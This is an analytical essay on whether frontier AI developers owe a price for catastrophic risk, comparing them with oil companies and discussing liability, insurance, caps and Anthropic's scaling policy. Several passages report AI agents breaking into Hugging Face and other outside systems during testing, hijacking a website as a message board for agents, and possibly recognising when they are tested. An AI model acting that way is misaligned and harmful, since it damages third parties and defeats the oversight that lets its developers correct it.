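Shue would be harder on the candid company. Because it published its projections, it could not claim ignorance, and it kept selling oil after cleaner alternatives became available. Like ExxonMobil, it would have to help repair the damage from its own fuel, but it would owe nothing for the extra emissions that a doubt campaign causes by delaying a carbon price.

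## Pricing catastrophic AI risk

On Heath's approach, an oil company should act as if it had to pay for the damage from its fuel. An AI developer could try to do the same, but most of the damage it might cause is uncertain. A new model may harm nobody, or terrorists may use it to design a virus that kills millions. Economists count the risk itself as a cost, because people would pay to avoid it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) writes that AI companies' actions have huge externalities and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient. If he is right, a developer that releases a dangerous model without paying for the risk is exploiting a market failure.

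### The expected cost of a release

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set health and safety rules. Hardly anyone could pay that much to escape certain death, but the figure is meant for small risks. As Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, it makes avoiding a 1% chance of one death worth $100,000. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1 in 100,000 chance is worth $100. A developer can therefore estimate the cost of a release as

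added chance of disaster × deaths × $10 million.

The table applies this to some invented probabilities.

| Added chance | Deaths | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.2 billion (everyone) | $820 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 8.2 billion (everyone) | $8.2 billion |

The two costs for extinction differ by a factor of 100 only because they use different probabilities. The EPA's estimates for a tonne of carbon dioxide vary by less than a factor of three, or seven if we include the older figure of $51. The value assigned to a life matters less than the probability. Ten million dollars is an American figure, and if the world average were $1 million, every cost in the table would fall by a factor of 10.

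Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, while his own baseline is 1%. These estimates are for AI as a whole, so a developer that wants to price one release also has to estimate how much of the risk that release adds.

Experience won't soon show how large the risk is either. If each release carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, humanity would still have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 releases. At 1 in 10 million, it would have a 99.99% chance. Surviving 1,000 releases is therefore almost equally likely under both estimates. Climate scientists, by contrast, can check a forecast against the warming that followed.

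A developer may not need to know the exact probability of extinction. Suppose a release is worth $50 billion to the company and its customers. The release covers its expected cost if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 1.6 million. The two estimates of that chance fall on opposite sides of this break-even point, whereas all the EPA's estimates were above the break-even point for the $40 barrel of oil, about $70 a tonne.

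A manager who is unsure should average the costs instead of picking the lower one. If she thinks risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally likely, she should expect a cost of $414 billion. To approve the $50 billion release, she would have to be about 95% sure that the lower estimate is right.

But averaging can also let a very unlikely theory determine the result. Suppose she gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a theory on which the release has a 1% chance of killing everyone. That theory alone adds $820 billion to the expected cost, enough to make almost any release fail. In practice she has to ignore some theories, and the efficiency rule doesn't specify which.

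### What developers pay now

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of proposals by the law professor Gabriel Weil, identifies two gaps in American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts have little room to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. A developer that takes reasonable precautions therefore pays nothing for the risk that remains. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* contrasts this with strict liability, under which someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for injuries even if he was careful. Weil would extend strict liability to frontier AI.

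Insurance premiums could also put a price on risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot that invents a company policy. But insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI, and catastrophes are already mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim.

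Trout notes that legislators in several states, including New York and California, have moved to address catastrophic AI risks in law. Such laws, like the European Union's AI Act, penalize developers for breaking rules, but a developer that complies pays nothing for the remaining risk. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary and puts no price on risk.

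A break-in in July 2026 shows that the victim can bear part of the cost when AI causes a small harm. OpenAI was testing models with reduced safety restrictions when the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Hugging Face did its own investigation, using an open model to review more than 17,000 actions because commercial AI tools refused to process the code. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue, but he asked OpenAI for full records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power.

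OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). A spokesperson confirmed that the two companies had met, and promised a technical report (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Hugging Face, the victim, therefore bore the cost of its own investigation. Even the computing power would not have repaid it directly, since Delangue wanted it for developers and researchers working on cyber defenses.

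### Damage that no company can pay for

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it may cause. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. It can lose no more than that, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone costs it at most $10 million in expected liability. The expected cost to the world is $820 billion, and the developer can ignore more than 99.99% of it.

The same chance of killing a million people also costs the company $10 million, because damages of $10 trillion would bankrupt it too. At $10 million per life, the company can pay for at most 100,000 deaths, so liability gives it no reason to prevent deaths beyond that number.

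Even the $10 million depends on somebody surviving to sue. Executives and shareholders would die too if everyone did, so they have a reason to take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. But that reason is weak if they consider only their own lives. An executive who values her life at $10 million would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.

Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the industry's main problem. He considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid it, but many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay if their investors had put in more money. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

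Trout argues instead that developers neglect catastrophic risk because they are racing for market share. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts gets a better product, so competition encourages that kind of safety work. Research on rare catastrophes brings no such advantage, and a startup that falls behind while doing it may lose its investors. This explanation is plausible, but Trout's comparison covers only losses that insurers could pay. No developer could pay for a loss of $10 trillion, so for the worst disasters the limit on liability adds to the pressure of the race.

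### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He would make developers pay before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind associated with catastrophic risk, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened.

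To charge the full expected cost, the court would have to set

punitive damages = expected cost of catastrophe / chance of the smaller accident.

Suppose the release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction also has a 1% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. After such an accident, the court would have to award $82 trillion, but the company could pay only $1 trillion. Its expected payment would therefore be $10 billion, which is 1,000 times what it faces under ordinary liability but only about 1% of the $820 billion in expected harm. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, the award would be $820 billion and the company could pay it in full. Weil's proposal therefore works best when warning accidents are much more likely than the catastrophe.

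*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and that doing so might violate constitutional due process. It also argues that suitable smaller accidents may be hard to find, and that the awards would be too indirect and noisy a signal to make developers more careful. These objections are serious because juries would have to estimate the same probabilities that experts dispute. A jury that estimated the probability at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million would make the award 100 times larger.

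Developers could also respond by preventing only the warning accidents. For example, a company might stop its agents from breaking into other companies during tests without making its next model any safer. Weil concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that the damages should depend heavily on how much measures against the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right thing to measure, but a court would need to understand the developer's safety work very well to measure it.

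In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view of Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), his framework combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

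### Compulsory insurance

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) takes nuclear power as a model. He would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it. The cap makes the risk insurable, but the public bears any loss above it.

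Insurance by itself makes a policyholder less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. To prevent this, insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practice or refuse to cover it. In a 2025 article, Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. He would not let a developer set up an insurer that covers only that developer, since the risk would stay with the same owners. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might benefit from a mandate, though it did not fund his research.

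The premium would do little by itself. If the chance of a claim is 1 in 100,000, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover is $200,000. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer insisting on better safety because it could lose $20 billion. Insurers will not cover extinction, but Trout expects precautions against lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that they have the same causes.

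*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses ways to raise more money, including bonds whose investors lose their capital if a catastrophe happens. It also considers making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer owes. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could together cover half of the $10 trillion in damages for a million deaths, and sharing liability would give each a reason to watch the others. Their combined expected liability for extinction would be only $50 million.

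Trout also suggests that governments could charge developers premiums for risks that no commercial insurer will take. A government could not pay anyone after human extinction, but he points out that the premiums would work like a Pigouvian tax and that the government could spend the money on safety. This avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays before the disaster. The government would still have to decide whether to charge $8.2 billion or $820 billion.

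### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones asks how much a society should spend to make AI safer, assuming that companies will develop it anyway. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

In his model, people can consume their income or spend part of it on reducing a single risk of extinction some years away. Spending is worthwhile, approximately, if

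ξ × T × W > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk in ten years, and spending could remove half of that risk. After discounting, he values the rest of an average American's life at about 120 years of consumption, so W is 120 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.6. If ξ is 0.5, the left-hand side is 3, so the first dollar of spending buys about $3 of safety.

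Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less, and the best level of spending under the baseline assumptions is 15.8% of GDP a year. That figure counts only people alive today, and it rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65.1% of the simulations. In 33.1%, it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

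These results make a good case against spending almost nothing, but they don't establish the right amount. Jones had no measurements of how well safety spending works, so he assumed that ξ could be anything from 0 to 0.99. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 and nothing else changes, the first dollar buys safety worth only about 0.3 cents, and society should spend nothing. His model also doesn't determine what one developer should pay.

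This is consistent with the expected cost of $820 billion, because a large expected cost justifies spending only if the money reduces it. If a developer could halve the chance of disaster with $1 billion of extra testing, it would reduce expected damage by $410 billion. It should do the testing even though, on Jones's assumptions, general spending on safety would not be worthwhile. A developer that knows what its own precautions achieve can therefore use the efficiency rule more easily than a government setting a national budget.

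### Managers' discretion

A manager who follows Heath's rule must still choose a probability, and that choice may decide whether a release goes ahead. *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy* (Bennett, 2022) argues that the market failures approach leaves managers much more discretion than it seems to. Bennett gives two reasons, neither specific to AI.

The first is uncertainty about what promotes efficiency. Bennett gives the example of an oil cartel whose high prices partly make up for unpriced carbon. Heath has compared critics who dwell on such cases to medical students who hear hoofbeats and think of zebras instead of horses. Bennett replies that the oil industry is too important to dismiss as a rare exception.

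Bennett also points out that several outcomes can be efficient while favouring different people. Suppose a soft drinks company can set its own price. Customers who are happy with how much they drink want a low price, while those who regret drinking so much may prefer a high one that helps them resist. The company must decide whose interests come first. AI raises a similar conflict. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a risky release that could speed up a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might refuse, and valuing every life at $10 million doesn't account for this disagreement.

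Bennett thinks managers should narrow their discretion by seeking democratic guidance. They should follow the purpose of the law where it is clear. But legislators rarely consider the detailed questions a company faces, and their silence does not mean they approve, so he relies mainly on public debate. For example, in 2015 the charity Médecins Sans Frontières began a campaign for cheaper pneumonia vaccines. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, the only producers, eventually agreed to let humanitarian organisations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price.

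An AI developer would find this harder, because public debate can't establish whether a release has a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone, and much of the relevant evidence is inside the company. But the public can decide how much risk it will accept and who should benefit, provided the developer publishes what it knows. Bennett warns that companies often finance supposedly independent groups to support them, which would make the guidance worthless. He also accepts that when the public is divided, managers have to fall back on their own judgment.

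### A price or a cap

A government could limit the risk instead of charging for it, for example by banning any release with more than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction. The government would not have to put a money value on human survival, but the ban would be less efficient than a charge. It would block a release worth $50 billion with a 1 in 5 million chance of causing extinction, although the expected cost is only $16.4 billion. It would also allow a release worth $1 billion with a 1 in 20 million chance, although the expected cost is $4.1 billion.

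In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when a regulator is unsure what restraint will cost, the case for a cap is stronger the more steeply the damage from each extra unit rises. Each additional 1 in 10 million chance of extinction adds the same expected damage, so his result does not favour a cap on extinction risk.

A cap, like a price, requires an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Regulators could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power that developers use in training. But they could also tax it, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Either policy would miss a dangerous model that needed little computing power.

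The better argument for a cap is that it can put the burden of proof on the developer. The government could forbid a model's release until the developer showed that the risk was below the limit. If the government instead charges $8.2 billion because its best guess is a 1 in 10 million chance that the model kills everyone, a rich company can pay and release the model even though the guess may be 100 times too low. A government can later raise a carbon tax that was too low, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. A price based on the pessimistic estimate would have much the same effect as a cap, because few companies could pay $820 billion.

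A developer can adopt this rule without waiting for a government. It can commit to a limit before it knows how dangerous a model is, let outsiders judge the evidence, and hold back the model if they are not convinced. It would have to accept that some of the models it held back were probably safe.

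## How far the oil verdicts apply to AI developers

No business ethicist appears to have applied Heath's market failures approach to frontier AI developers, so a verdict on them has to be reasoned from the oil case. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supplies some of the economics by listing the catastrophic risk from frontier development among the externalities that a tax on AI might target. Other writers have compared AI developers with oil companies, but mostly to criticise how companies influence public debate. They have said little about what a developer may build or sell.

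### Earlier comparisons

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the oil industry as a warning about knowledge that companies hold privately. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about the expansion of fossil fuels, six months after the engineer John Laurmann had told its climate task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The report concludes that outside risk assessment could have rewarded energy companies for innovating responsibly. This lesson applies easily to AI developers because much of the evidence about a new model is inside the company that trained it.

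*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares calls to wait for more evidence about AI with the doubt campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. It asks readers to guess whether quotations came from recent AI pundits or the older industries. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute extends the comparison to the money that technology companies spend on research and culture. These comparisons are good reasons to check who pays for an argument. But some people who ask for more evidence are right to, and the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much weaker than the evidence for global warming was in 1995.

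Others compare the companies' motives. Pringle (2024) reports an AI researcher's remark that asking Big Tech to police AI is like asking oil companies to solve climate change. Readers of Akash's *Linkpost*, which shares a response to OpenAI by the blogger Scott Alexander, discuss an analogy with ExxonMobil.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies do the opposite of what tobacco companies did. American cigarette executives met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research, while AI companies, he argues, fill public debate with warnings of possible future dangers. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. These companies are therefore more like the candid oil company in the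 earlier example than like ExxonMobil.

### Seven differences

AI developers differ from oil companies in ways that push their duties in both directions.

| Difference from oil | Makes a developer's duties stricter | Makes them looser |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers lead the field | one company's restraint can change the total risk | close rivals can soon catch up |
| The worst harm is possible, not under way | precautions can still prevent it | nobody can price it exactly |
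| Developers design the model | they cannot leave safety to customers | a safer design may be enough |
| Developers and customers are in danger too | | owners already have some reason to take care |
| Nobody can repair an extreme catastrophe | prevention has to do all the work | |
| Outsiders may benefit greatly | | delay can cost lives |
| People depend less on new models than on energy | necessity is a weak excuse | |

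If ExxonMobil stopped producing and nobody replaced its fuel, world emissions would fall by less than 2%. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier of AI. If he is right, either company could probably change the total risk from AI by a much larger share.

An oil executive can expect most of the damage from his product to fall on strangers, but an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developers. The charge of exploitation therefore fits developers less naturally, and sceptics argue that the shared danger leaves developers no incentive to race recklessly. Sharing the risk still does not entitle developers to impose it on others, just as a drunk driver's risk to his own life does not stop other people on the road from having a complaint against him.

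The benefits are harder to dismiss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has an interest in believing this, but patients would gain even if they never bought anything from his company. Suppose a new model would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then cost about 115,000 lives. Counting only people alive today, it would be worth that price if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

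115,000 / 8.2 billion = about 1 in 71,000.

If the delay reduced the chance by only 1 in a million, it would save about 8,200 lives in expectation, but 14 times as many people would die because the treatments came later. This assumes that the delay would hold up the treatments by the full six weeks. It might not, because hospitals and regulators could still be working through the previous model's discoveries.

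The benefits to weigh are therefore those that a delay would postpone, which are usually far smaller than everything AI might ever achieve. Customers can keep using existing models during the delay. Few people depend on an unreleased AI model the way a town in 1950 depended on coal when it had no other way to heat its homes.

### Lawfulness and the price of risk

The verdict that a lawful profit is not enough carries over to AI if the risk is real and nobody charges developers for it. A developer can reply, as Friedman would, that an elected government has decided to allow the risk. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The appeal to elected government is a somewhat better defense for AI than for oil, because American voters would be among the victims of a catastrophe and have a strong reason to make their government prevent one. But about 96%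 of the people at risk live outside the United States. Holding back a lawful model also doesn't overrule the voters, any more than leaving an oil field unopened does.

The duty to apply a shadow price applies to AI developers only in a weaker form. It depends on the company being able to estimate the damage, but defensible estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a factor of 100. A developer can instead commit in advance to a limit on the risk and let outsiders judge whether a model is within it.

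Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) goes some way towards this. The company aims for its models' benefits to the world to exceed their costs, which is an efficiency test that doesn't require compensating anyone. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it redacts much of a report on the most capable models, it must have at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer may publish criticism, including of the redactions.

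However, the policy does not require Anthropic to state a probability or a money value. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is probably honest, since the tests keep changing, but it leaves the company free to choose the standard after seeing the results. An oil company would have similar freedom if it picked its own social cost of carbon after drilling. In most cases, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer make the final decision.

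### Safer products

Shue's demand that companies modify or replace a harmful product applies more strongly to AI developers than to oil companies, which cannot sell petrol that contains no carbon. A developer chooses how to train a model, which requests it refuses, who may use it, and whether outsiders can download it. A customer who uses a model to plan an attack shares the blame, but the developer could have built different safeguards. Developers who release a model for anyone to download and adapt give up some of this control, which leaves them in a position closer to an oil company's.

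Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts the premise behind this duty. He says that people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If so, a developer that releases a model without doing the careful work to reduce those risks exposes people to avoidable danger. On Shue's principle, lost profit is no more an excuse for the developer than it is for an oil company.

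The duty also requires safeguards that work. An oil company can show that it has stored as much carbon dioxide as its product emits. No test gives comparable assurance about an advanced AI model, especially if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely.

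If nobody can make a model safe enough, the developer has to replace it with a less capable or less autonomous one, or hold it back. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would make that choice for companies by banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. The ban resembles a phase-out of fossil fuels, but it would forbid a product that does not exist yet, so households would not lose anything they already depend on.

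### Honesty and lobbying

The duty not to mislead applies to AI developers even without an estimate of the risk. A developer that hides a dangerous test result wrongs its customers and the public whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows why this duty matters. Its agents had hijacked a German website and used it as a message board for other agents, and officials knew for weeks without disclosing it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The damage was small, but outsiders needed the information to judge whether the company could control its systems.

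AI developers can also mislead people by exaggerating the dangers of their products. An oil company gained nothing from claiming that its fuel would destroy the world, but an AI developer can persuade investors that its model is valuable by warning that it is dangerously powerful. Developers should therefore apply the same standard to alarming claims as to reassuring ones. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. This rule is useful because a company could otherwise report only the small addition.

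Written reports can still become a formality. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another as its own policy. The company discloses this, so it isn't deceiving anyone. But he worries that any developer could meet a legal reporting requirement without revealing much.

AI developers, like oil companies, have a duty not to obstruct rules that would correct a market failure. They may still oppose a badly designed law, just as an oil company may explain what a carbon tax would cost. OpenAI's record is mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate in 2023 to require licences and outside audits, then told lawmakers in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

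OpenAI changed its position again in September 2026. It called for mandatory federal rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. It said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. People should be able to change their minds when the evidence changes, but OpenAI still shares responsibility for any delay its earlier lobbying caused, just as an oil company does if it helped defeat a carbon price and later supports one.

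Amodei's proposals for legislation don't include a price on risk. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that new rules should not weaken existing liability, and that developers should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. The risk that remains despite reasonable care would still have no price, though strict enough safety standards could make up for that.

### Repair before and after a disaster

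The duty to repair past harm applies to ordinary accidents. Hugging Face could trace its break-in to OpenAI's models far more easily than a farmer can trace a drought to Chevron, so OpenAI had less reason than an oil company to dispute what it owed. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models hacked outside systems during testing, and it owes repair for any losses that resulted.

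A developer cannot defend a risky release by promising to repair the harm, because an extreme catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate or cause more damage than any company could pay for.

It is less clear what a developer owes if it takes a risk and no harm results. Nobody has a loss to recover, so compensation makes no sense. But the developer has kept money that it would have paid under a fair charge for the risk. Grasso's idea of disgorgement suggests that it should put that money into a fund for safety research, which would be more like paying a late insurance premium than repairing harm.

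### If the danger is exaggerated

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses a version of this argument, in which such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation, and leads the public to discuss future dangers instead of present ones. The paper replies that executives in many industries promote self-regulation, so talk of extinction does not explain why AI executives do it. It adds that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

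That is a reasonable answer to the charge of distraction, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. The Ethics Centre treats both climate change and loss of human control over AI as civilisation-scale risks. But the evidence for the two is very different, since estimates of AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgment and smaller incidents.

If the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, its shadow price should be too, and a developer has no reason to hold back a useful model because of it. The developer must still be honest and repair the damage from accidents its models cause, and it may not obstruct rules against fraud, cyberattacks or other present harms. Executives who sincerely overestimated the danger would have made a mistake, but those who invented it to attract investment would have misled the public. Kayser-Bril's comparison with the tobacco industry would be even more damaging to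 the executives who invented the danger.

A company cannot avoid its duties by citing critics whose views its own leaders reject. If Amodei believes the danger is serious, he has to act on that belief until he has good reason to change it.

### Developers that ask for rules

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development. He said AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become much faster since the summer. He also feared that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

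OpenAI wrote on 9 September that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments". It asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reports. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also supported a plan to require third-party safety reviews of AI companies' technology.

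A developer that warns the public and asks for rules meets its duty not to mislead, if it also discloses the embarrassing details. It also meets Heath's condition for citing competition as an excuse, at least from when it starts asking for rules. But a warning does not make a model safer, and people who hear it have not agreed to the risk. The developer still has to take the precautions it can afford while it waits for the law.

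In November, Amodei acknowledged that requests are not enough by describing what Anthropic was doing on its own. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and said it would extend the delay if it had not made enough progress by January.

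The company is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to improve the next generation. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. If safety requires at least 60 days, Anthropic's own period is 46 days too short.

Amodei could answer that the 14 days are a first trial, and that a longer wait would help rivals who do not wait at all. That would justify the missing 46 days only if waiting longer would endanger something more important than market share. Anthropic's survival doesn't seem to be at risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company was leading the race, had had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. When Amodei announced the delay, its shares rose by about 8% in early trading to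 $98.85, above the offering price of $83, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the effect of a delay, but it doesn't suggest that another six weeks would threaten the company.

Other critics suspect the companies ask for rules because rules would help them. NDTV reports that some people close to the White House say the developers want to protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who thinks developers with large legal teams would write the rules themselves.

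A company can profit from a good rule, just as the firm in Marshall and Parra's model can profit from a tax on its own carbon. The details of the rule matter more than the company's motive for supporting it. OpenAI says federal rules should cover only the few companies that build the most powerful models and should not restrict models that anyone may download. A small startup would be exempt at first but might find the rules expensive to follow once it could compete with OpenAI. Exempting all downloadable models, however dangerous they became, would also leave some of the risk uncontrolled.

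Outsiders need to check whether developers keep their promises. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have had access to new Claude models similar to that of Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks such arrangements fall short of the full access developers promised, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. That is understandable, but evaluators can't judge whether a training method is safe without seeing it.

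The law the developers want may not come soon. Punto Informatico notes that a Democratic majority in the new Congress could improve its chances, but Trump could still veto it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise would be worth more if he said what evidence would convince him.

### The less careful rival

Many developers could say that if they stopped, a less careful company would take the lead. Anthropic put a version of this argument into its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new policy, Anthropic says that the total risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong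 safeguards, the world could become less safe because the least careful companies would set the pace.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who pushed for the policy change notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had promised to pause on its own, and says the company is responsible for that impression.

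Under the new policy, how long Anthropic will delay depends partly on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
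| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic. Competitors also keep their work secret, so "clear evidence" about their unreleased models is hard to get. The firmest of the three commitments therefore doesn't bind Anthropic when it is unsure how large its lead is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

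Heath would recognise the complaint about competition, but he treats it at most as an excuse for doing something wrong. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that if pausing would make the world less safe, continuing is justified and the company has nothing to apologise for. That claim depends on what a pause would achieve.

Suppose that a developer leads its rivals by L months, pauses for p months, and the rivals keep working at the same speed. The world's most capable model then arrives later by

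delay = the smaller of p and L.

A developer that leads by three months and pauses for six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks. If it pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only three months, because a rival overtakes it. A short pause by a leading developer can still achieve more than withholding oil does, because an oil company's rivals begin to replace its fuel as soon as the price rises. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week pause is well within the lead that a front-runner might have.

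If only the arrival of the first dangerous model mattered, a developer that was not in the lead would achieve nothing by pausing. But a rival's model does not make the developer's own model disappear. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 3% chance, and that the two risks are independent. If both continue, the world faces a risk of

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 3.97%.

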